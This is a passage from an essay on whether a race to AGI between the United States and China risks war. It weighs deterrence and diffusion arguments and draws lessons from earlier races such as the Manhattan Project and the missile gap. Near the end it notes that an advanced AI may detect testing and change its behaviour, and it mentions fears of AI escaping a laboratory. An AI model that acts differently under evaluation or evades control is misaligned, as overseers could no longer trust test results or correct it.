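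He puts more weight on resilience, including dispersed data centres, spare capacity and better cyber defences. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to deter an attack. Resilience conflicts with MAIM, which relies on both sides staying vulnerable. A more resilient American programme would be harder to sabotage, but a Chinese government that feared domination might then decide it had to act before the work was finished. Resilience is safer if that fear is weak to begin with.

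### The case that AGI would be decisive

Amadori and colleagues explain the reasoning behind the "dominance doctrine". Once AI can do most AI research, progress depends on the quality of the AI rather than the number of human researchers. The leader's better AI makes faster progress, so the lead keeps growing. Even a six-month lead could then be worth years of progress at today's rate.

The leader could then put its automated researchers to work on weapons. They might develop coordinated drone swarms, cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate, and missile defences that stop a nuclear strike. Leopold Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. With enough of these advantages, the leader could use threats or war to force other countries to shut down their AI programmes.

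This would require factories as well as ideas. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects an industrial explosion to follow the explosion in research, as AI and robots build more factories and robots. It also suggests that authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster, because they can save more of their output and ignore environmental rules. The first country to develop AGI could therefore fall behind another in building what AGI had designed. China already has about five times as many factory robots in operation as the United States.

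### What would stand in the way

Fearon doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power conquer another, although he formalised much of the logic behind preventive war. In his chapter of the RAND collection, he argues that to do so, a country with AGI would need either to destroy all of its enemy's nuclear weapons at once or to defend itself almost perfectly against them.

A strike that disarmed a nuclear-armed enemy would require finding and destroying its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole operation. If success depended on 1,000 independent steps and each worked 99.9% of the time, all of them would work only about 37% of the time. AGI might improve each step, but the enemy could add decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or hide submarines in inland lakes.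 Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't rule out retaliation, because the enemy could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country or launch them from underwater vehicles near its ports.

Fearon's best example is North Korea. It has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous. He compares war before nuclear weapons to wrestling, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more can bid higher by accepting more risk. Even enormous economic growth from AGI would not let the United States safely invade China.

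Fearon accepts that AGI could bring smaller advantages. It could help a country seize or defend disputed territory, and better targeting might help China disable American forces near Taiwan. If AGI made nuclear forces look vulnerable, countries would also race to protect them, which would be dangerous in itself. Fearon has little answer to the possibility of an AI that could manipulate a country's leaders at will, noting only that nuclear weapons might then be a minor worry. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, think sole possession of superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether.

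A lead in AI also takes time to turn into military power, because even a brilliant drone design needs suppliers, production lines, electricity, trained crews and officers who know how to use it. Bauschard asks why people treat a lead in models as decisive while manufacturing, energy and logistics "fade into the background". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a rival could also steal the leader's model in the meantime.

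Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, earlier in some fields than in others, so no one would gain complete dominance all at once. He wrote this in early 2026. Amodei says AI began speeding up AI research across the industry around that summer, which makes a gradual transition less certain. Faster AI research doesn't remove the delays in building and testing weapons, but it could give rivals less time to respond.

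### Ding's argument from history

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, offers a different reason to doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he studies three industrial revolutions and concludes that the countries that spread general-purpose technologies most widely through their economies gained the most. Inventing a technology or leading its most advanced industry mattered less.

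In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economic power, largely by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its manufacturing. A century later, Japan dominated much of consumer electronics and memory chips, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It didn't, and Ding's explanation is that computers were used more widely in the American economy. His theory emphasises schools and other institutions that train large numbers of ordinary engineers, because a few brilliant inventors can't install new technology in every factory.

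In 2023, Ding and Allan Dafoe extended this kind of argument to armies. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, Ding and Dafoe thought it unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance.

If Ding is right, a country could reach AGI second and still gain more from it than the country that got there first. RAND researchers similarly suggested in July 2026 that countries that lose the race to advanced AI could pull ahead later if they were better at managing its risks and recovering from failures.

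Ding's history is a weaker guide if AGI can do research by itself. Machine tools and computers still needed people to design their successors, so an early lead didn't grow automatically. His cases also span decades and mainly concern economic power, whereas the dominance doctrine predicts a military advantage within a few years. A country could be right to favor diffusion in the long run and still be in danger during those few years. Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence therefore answers the fear of sudden conquest more directly, while Ding's better explains why a country might prosper without winning the race.

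### What Beijing believes

These arguments affect the risk of war through d, a lagging government's estimate of the chance that it will be dominated. If Beijing accepts Ding's view and puts that chance at 5%, none of the attacks in the table is worthwhile as long as it thinks nuclear war would be three times as bad as domination. If American claims persuade it that the chance is 40%, both covert sabotage and a large cyberattack become worthwhile, even though the balance of forces is the same.

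American companies and politicians could change Beijing's estimate without intending to. Amodei has written that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Statements like this help make the case for chip controls in Washington, but Chinese officials can also read them and see that the advantage would be over China.

The evidence from 2026 mostly suggests that Beijing has not adopted the dominance doctrine. The five-year plan gave general AI only half a sentence, and officials limited imports of advanced American chips. Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which applications matter as much as the best models, and they see no approaching moment of strategic defeat. In September, VandeHei described Chinese officials as focused on domestic uses of AI that they can monitor and steer. *AI Armageddon looks different from China*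 (2026), a Straits Times opinion column from the same month, argued that Beijing worries less about rogue AI than about people using AI to tear society apart.

Signs of a change appeared in November. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals of its own during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The warning may represent only the journal's view, and the journal did not call for slowing AI development.

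Chinese companies have also begun to talk openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improvement a very plain idea. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly expect AGI but not superintelligence. If so, they accept the first step of the dominance doctrine, automated research, but not its conclusion that the winner will be overwhelmingly powerful.

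The *Qiushi* warning also concerns loss of control, a different fear from American domination. Fear of losing control gives Beijing a reason to cooperate, and Trump said on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. But it could also be a reason for sabotage, because an AI that escaped from an American laboratory would threaten China even if Washington meant no harm.

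## What earlier technology races show

A government that suspects its rival of racing to AGI has little firm evidence. Governments had similarly little about their rivals' work on atomic bombs, long-range missiles and biological weapons. Historians can now compare what officials believed with what their rivals were doing, and in all three cases one side misread the other or was preparing for a race that the other had not joined.

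### The German atomic bomb

German chemists discovered in December 1938 that neutrons could split uranium nuclei. Physicists soon realised that this might make a bomb possible, and many who had fled the Nazis feared that Germany would build one first. Their warnings helped start the American and British programmes.

Germany gave up on building an atomic bomb quickly in the first half of 1942. According to the historian Mark Walker, the German army's weapons office decided that the research could not affect the outcome of the war and handed it to a civilian agency. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* reports that the physicist Werner Heisenberg told officials in June that he doubted a bomb was feasible, and the idea went no further. Heisenberg did persuade the armaments minister, Albert Speer, to keep supporting uranium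 research, partly because the Americans were probably doing the same. Germany kept a small research programme while the United States began to build factories.

That same month Arthur Compton, who led plutonium research in Chicago, warned that German atomic bombs might fall on the United States in 1943. Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, points out that Compton had seen no intelligence about German work. He assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew and would therefore be building a bomb. He was right about their knowledge but overestimated their effort. German officials thought a bomb would be harder to build than the Americans did, and they considered it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed.

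It took the Allies almost three years to become certain of this.

| Date | What Allied officials thought |
|---|---|
| June 1942 | Compton fears German bombs within a year or so |
| End of 1943 | British intelligence concludes that the German programme is going nowhere |
| January 1944 | General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, agrees that a German bomb is unlikely but won't rule it out |
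| June 1944 | Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, describes the race with Germany in the past tense |
| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, after inspecting captured laboratories and documents, concludes that Germany has no bomb |
| Spring 1945 | Groves is finally convinced, once the Allies hold the German scientists and their materials |

Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) suggests that the Allies could have known much earlier, because a British spy in Berlin, Paul Rosbaud, heard about the German decision within days. Knowing earlier probably would not have changed much. Groves did not accept a far more thorough British assessment 18 months later, so he is unlikely to have stopped work over what a spy had heard in a restaurant. He reasoned that failing to find a German project did not prove there wasn't one. This was defensible given how terrible a Nazi bomb would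 have been, but it meant that almost no evidence could have persuaded him to slow down.

Haydn Belfield, in *Are you really in a race?*, calls the Manhattan Project a sprint based on a mistake and thinks it may have brought nuclear weapons forward by about a decade. The claim about timing is speculative, and calling the project a mistake from the start is too harsh on the scientists who raised the alarm, since the American and German programmes had achieved similar results until the summer of 1942. The mistake was to keep racing after Germany had dropped out, which is when the United States spent nearly all the money. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, it spent about $15 million in the first three years of its programme and $1.8 billion in the next three.

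### Why the work continued

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, joined the project to deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account* he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then American allies. By the end of the year Rotblat could see that Germany had no bomb. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

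Wellerstein writes that no other scientist at Los Alamos left for this reason. Rotblat later asked why the others had stayed, since many of them had also joined because of Germany. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. He thought most were content to let somebody else decide how to use their work. He was not allowed to discuss his own reasons before he left, so he could not try to change his colleagues' minds.

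The Manhattan Project began as a way to deter Germany if it built an atomic bomb, and ended by producing bombs to use against Japan, which had none. The war with Japan was a real reason to continue, whatever one thinks of the bombings, but it was a new one. By the time the German threat disappeared, the project had factories, a budget and thousands of people who wanted it to succeed, so nobody decided afresh whether to go on. A company that says it is building AGI because China might build it first could likewise continue after learning that China was not trying.

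### Checking whether a test could destroy the world

The Manhattan Project also faced a possible catastrophe that would have killed people on every side. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the heat of a nuclear explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the fusion released energy faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction would spread and burn the whole atmosphere.

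Compton later said that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run that risk. In the race models, this counts as low enmity, because he considered the disaster much worse than a rival's victory. He did not have to choose, because Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, estimated that the explosion would not be hot or dense enough, and further calculations reassured Teller too.

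*Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) describes how little evidence there was that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse when the first test took place in July 1945. Teller and two colleagues wrote their report on the question a year later. They calculated that the air would always lose energy faster than fusion would produce it. Because they had no measurements, they assumed that fusion was about as easy as the size of the nuclei allowed. Experiments in the 1950s showed that it was harder than that, so the true margin of safety was larger than they had calculated.

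People still disagree about how sure the scientists were. A 1959 magazine article reported that Compton had approved the test after putting the odds of disaster at slightly less than three in a million. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million. Bethe rejected the idea of odds and wrote in a letter, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that ignition was "simply impossible".

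Bethe was right about the physics, but Ord asks whether anyone should have relied on that. The calculations were secret, so no outsider reviewed them, and the people who made them wanted the bomb to work. In 1954, scientists from the same laboratory predicted that the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test would yield 5 megatons. The explosion was three times as powerful as predicted because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. They had spent longer on the yield calculation than on the one about the atmosphere.

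The chance that a risk calculation is wrong can matter more than its result. Suppose a calculation puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that it contains a serious error, in which case the true risk is one in ten. The overall risk is then about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the possible error. Ord suggests that a second team could have done the calculation independently, and that another could have been told to find the best case against the test. Neither would have required giving up secrecy, and AI companies could do both today.

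### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. American officials began to fear a "missile gap", in which the Soviets would soon have enough ICBMs to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this fear by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

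The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) records that the agencies disagreed about how many long-range missiles the Soviets had. Better intelligence, much of it from the first spy satellites, then forced a large correction, which appears in the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). A memo in the same collection shows that officials already doubted their figures that summer. Historians now put the true number at four, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*.

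| Source | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| Air Force forecast, made in 1960 | 200 |
| CIA forecast, made in 1960 | 150 |
| Army and Navy forecast, made in 1960 | 50 |
| Official estimate, June 1961 | 50–100 |
| Official estimate, September 1961 | 10–25 |
| Air Force dissent from the September estimate | about 50 |
| Historians' figure | 4 |

Belfield, drawing on the memoirs of the former military analyst Daniel Ellsberg, writes that the 1961 estimate put the number of missiles at four. But the published document shows that the agencies' corrected figure was still several times too high.

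The Soviets could probably have built many more ICBMs. Their first model needed an expensive launch pad and took hours to prepare, as NTI's *Plesetsk Cosmodrome* explains, so they deployed only a few and concentrated on designing a better one. American analysts had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce and assumed that Soviet leaders would want that many. Compton had reasoned about Germany in much the same way.

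The mistake also served domestic interests. The Air Force wanted more missiles, and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* points out that alarm about Soviet strength suited the Democrats who hoped to win the presidency in 1960. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap and won. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, his defence secretary recalls that it took him only three or four weeks in office to find that the United States was ahead. It had about 6,000 nuclear warheads for long-range use, compared with about 300 for the Soviet Union.

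McNamara recommended a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles in November 1962, more than a year after the intelligence agencies had cut their estimate. One White House adviser thought about 400 would be enough, while the Air Force wanted 3,000. McNamara explained that new missiles would take five to seven years to arrive, so he had to plan for the Soviet force of the late 1960s. He planned for what he called the "most probable worst case". Congress was also pressing him to buy more. The myth of the gap was therefore only one cause of the build-up, but McNamara said on a secret White House tape that it "did great harm", according to the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

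The harm was partly to American security. McNamara thought that a Soviet leader facing 20 American warheads for each of his own might fire first in a crisis, before he lost all of his. McNamara was therefore pleased to hear that the Soviets were protecting their missile sites, and a senator called for his resignation when he said so. According to McNamara's "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), the United States then had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 656 missile launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers.

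Learning the truth did not immediately ease tensions. In October 1961 a Pentagon official, Roswell Gilpatric, announced publicly that the United States was far ahead. Belfield argues that Khrushchev took this as a deliberate humiliation, and that it may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year later. A private message would have given Khrushchev the same information. Accurate information about a rival reduces the temptation to race, but publishing it can frighten or embarrass the side that is behind.

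### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, and the country then destroyed its stocks. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons completely. Soviet leaders then secretly expanded their own programme until it was the largest in history, with tens of thousands of employees. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to be making vaccines and other civilian products.

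Belfield attributes this partly to a Soviet belief that the Americans were ahead in genetics and would cheat. American intelligence may have strengthened that belief. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, reported that the FBI had used double agents to feed Moscow false information about a secret American programme. There were also domestic motives, as Soviet generals wanted the weapons and ambitious biologists had found a way to get money for modern genetics.

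In April 1979 a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores into the air. At least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted that the military was responsible. An American team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been, and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. After the leak, the Soviets moved anthrax production to Kazakhstan and continued the programme.

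This case is the strongest evidence against expecting a rival to return restraint. The United States sacrificed little by giving up biological weapons, because it had nuclear weapons and its generals doubted that germs would be much use in battle. The Soviet Union still did the opposite. If restraint that took so little sacrifice won no trust, an American company or government that slowed its AI work at great expense could not count on China to follow.

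The case is weaker evidence against an agreement that both sides can check, because the convention had no inspections. Soviet officials who suspected the Americans of cheating had no way to confirm that they weren't, and American officials who suspected the Soviets could prove nothing until a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989. Nixon's decision also did no obvious damage to American security. The United States could still deter an attack, and it had one fewer programme in which a dangerous accident could happen.

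### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

Historians often blame haste for two accidents in the race to the Moon. On 27 January 1967 a fire killed three American astronauts inside their Apollo 1 spacecraft during a rehearsal on the launch pad. On 24 April the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachutes of Soyuz 1 failed.

NASA's review board could not identify exactly what started the Apollo fire, though it suspected an electrical fault. It found that the fire was deadly because the cabin was full of pure oxygen at high pressure and contained a lot of material that burned easily. The hatch also opened inwards, and the crew needed at least 90 seconds to open it. Because the rocket had no fuel, NASA had not classified the rehearsal as dangerous and had no adequate rescue plan.

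Several of these faults had little to do with the schedule. NASA had chosen pure oxygen years earlier to save weight and keep the cabin simple, and its previous spacecraft had used it without a fire, which made people complacent. An internal NASA review in 1965 had also found serious management and quality problems at the company that built the spacecraft. A clearer sign of haste is that the company delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes still to make, and hundreds more followed. With more time, NASA would probably have finished the spacecraft before putting people in it, but it might well still have used pure oxygen.

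Schedule pressure explains more of the Soyuz accident. Soviet engineers had tried to fly the spacecraft three times without a crew. One broke up on its return, one never left the pad because its rocket caught fire, and one came back with a hole burned in it. But the Soviet Union had not flown a cosmonaut for two years, and its leaders wanted a spectacular meeting of two spacecraft in orbit. Asif Siddiqi, a historian of the Soviet space programme, describes this pressure using participants' diaries and memoirs. The popular story that Komarov knew he was going to die rests on much weaker evidence.

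The parachute fault on Soyuz 1 was a mistake in design or manufacture, which an unhurried team could also have made. But because the Soviets were in a hurry, they put a man on board before the spacecraft had completed one flight without serious trouble. If Soyuz 1 had flown without a crew, it would still have crashed, but nobody would have died.

These accidents fit Hill and Stein's finding that competition makes capable people rush. But some hurried decisions turned out well. In August 1968 NASA began planning to send Apollo 8 around the Moon that December, partly because the Soviets might do it first, and the flight succeeded. The leader in a race can also sometimes stop without losing. After the Apollo fire, NASA spent 21 months redesigning the spacecraft before flying a crew again, and still landed on the Moon in July 1969.

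Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing in May 1961, but the Soviet leadership did not formally approve its own landing programme until August 1964. The American effort helped draw in a rival, which supports the worry that racing to AGI could provoke China, but the Soviets joined too late to win.

### Covid-19 vaccines

Vaccine developers in 2020 were in a hurry too, but largely avoided trading safety for speed. Regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine in December, eleven months after Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus. The previous fastest vaccine to be developed, for mumps, took about four years.

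Much of the time saved had previously been spent waiting. A company normally finishes one stage of testing a vaccine before it pays for the next, and builds a factory only when it knows the vaccine works. In 2020 companies overlapped the stages, and governments paid for manufacturing before the results came in. The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, committed more than $10 billion to several vaccines at once. If one failed, the government would throw away the doses and lose the money spent on them, but no patient would be harmed.

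Developers still ran large trials. Pfizer's had about 44,000 participants and Moderna's about 30,000, with half of them receiving a placebo. The American regulator asked for about two months of safety data after the last dose, although this ruled out approval before the November election. In September nine competing companies publicly promised not to seek approval until large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. Russia, however, had approved its Sputnik V vaccine in August after testing it on 76 people, before completing a large trial. The vaccine later appeared to work, but Russia could not have known that when it approved it.

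Even large trials can miss rare harms. If 20,000 people receive a vaccine and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 6,700. The AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines caused dangerous blood clots in roughly one in 100,000 recipients, and doctors discovered the clots only after millions of people had received the vaccines. Regulators could still restrict the vaccines at that point because the harm came one patient at a time.

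The vaccine effort had advantages that an AGI project lacks. Scientists had worked on similar viruses and on the new vaccine technology for years, and the virus was spreading so fast that trials produced results quickly. Vaccines had an agreed test of success, and an independent regulator decided whether each one passed. Companies also lost much less by coming second than they would in a race for AGI, because governments had promised to buy from several of them. AI developers have no comparable test of whether a system will stay under human control. They could still copy part of the method by paying in advance for evaluators and the computers they need, so that testing can start as soon as a model is ready.

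### Which lessons hold

Overestimating a rival is common. Besides the German bomb and the missile gap, Belfield describes a "bomber gap" in the mid-1950s, when American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers. The United States expanded its own fleet to more than 2,500, while the Soviets produced only 93 of the model that caused the alarm. These cases are good precedents for the view that today's AGI race is a fiction.

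Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American officials expected the Soviets to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but they took four years, with much help from spies. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, American estimates in the 1960s, after the missile gap, tended to be too low because analysts did not realise how much the Soviet leadership would sacrifice to catch up. In these cases, governments overestimated rivals that had not committed to racing and underestimated those that had. If the same is true of AI, Washington may be exaggerating Beijing's present interest in AGI while underestimating how fast China would move if it decided to race.

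Programmes often outlive the reasons for starting them, as the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme did. But they can be stopped. Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, and NASA cancelled its last planned Moon landings after it had won the race. It helped that everyone could see when somebody had landed on the Moon, whereas nobody has agreed on what would count as winning the AI race.

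Verification made a large difference where it was possible. Satellites could photograph missile sites, so the missile gap lasted only about four years. A secret anthrax plant looks much like a vaccine factory, and the Soviet programme stayed hidden for far longer. Frontier AI data centres, like missile sites, are large enough to find, but as with an anthrax plant, an observer outside the building can't tell whether the developer is training a dangerous model or how carefully it is testing one.

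The cases do not show that haste always causes harm or usually leads to catastrophe. None of these races has killed anywhere near 100 million people, although the nuclear arms race created weapons that could. The cases also do not show that a rival will copy restraint, or that learning the truth is enough to stop a race.

### The limits of historical comparison

There are only a few of these cases, and people remember them because a mistaken race makes a more surprising story than one in which both sides were trying to win, such as the race to build the hydrogen bomb. They can therefore show how governments go wrong, but not what share of races are mistaken. Historians also judge each case knowing how it ended. Groves's caution looks excessive now, but it would have looked wise if the Germans had hidden a second laboratory.

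Ord recommends using the history of the bomb for hints about the dangers of AI, but not as a detailed guide. He expected AI to differ in important ways, because the world was not close to total war and companies would do much of the work. He hoped there would be no similar arms race, but that hope looks weaker after four years of chip controls and talk of dominance.

The biggest difference from AI is that none of these earlier technologies could act on its own. A missile does not behave better during an inspection, and an atomic bomb can't help design its successor or copy itself to another country. The scientists who worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere were studying nitrogen, which follows the same laws before, during and after a test. An advanced AI system may detect that it is being tested and change its behavior.
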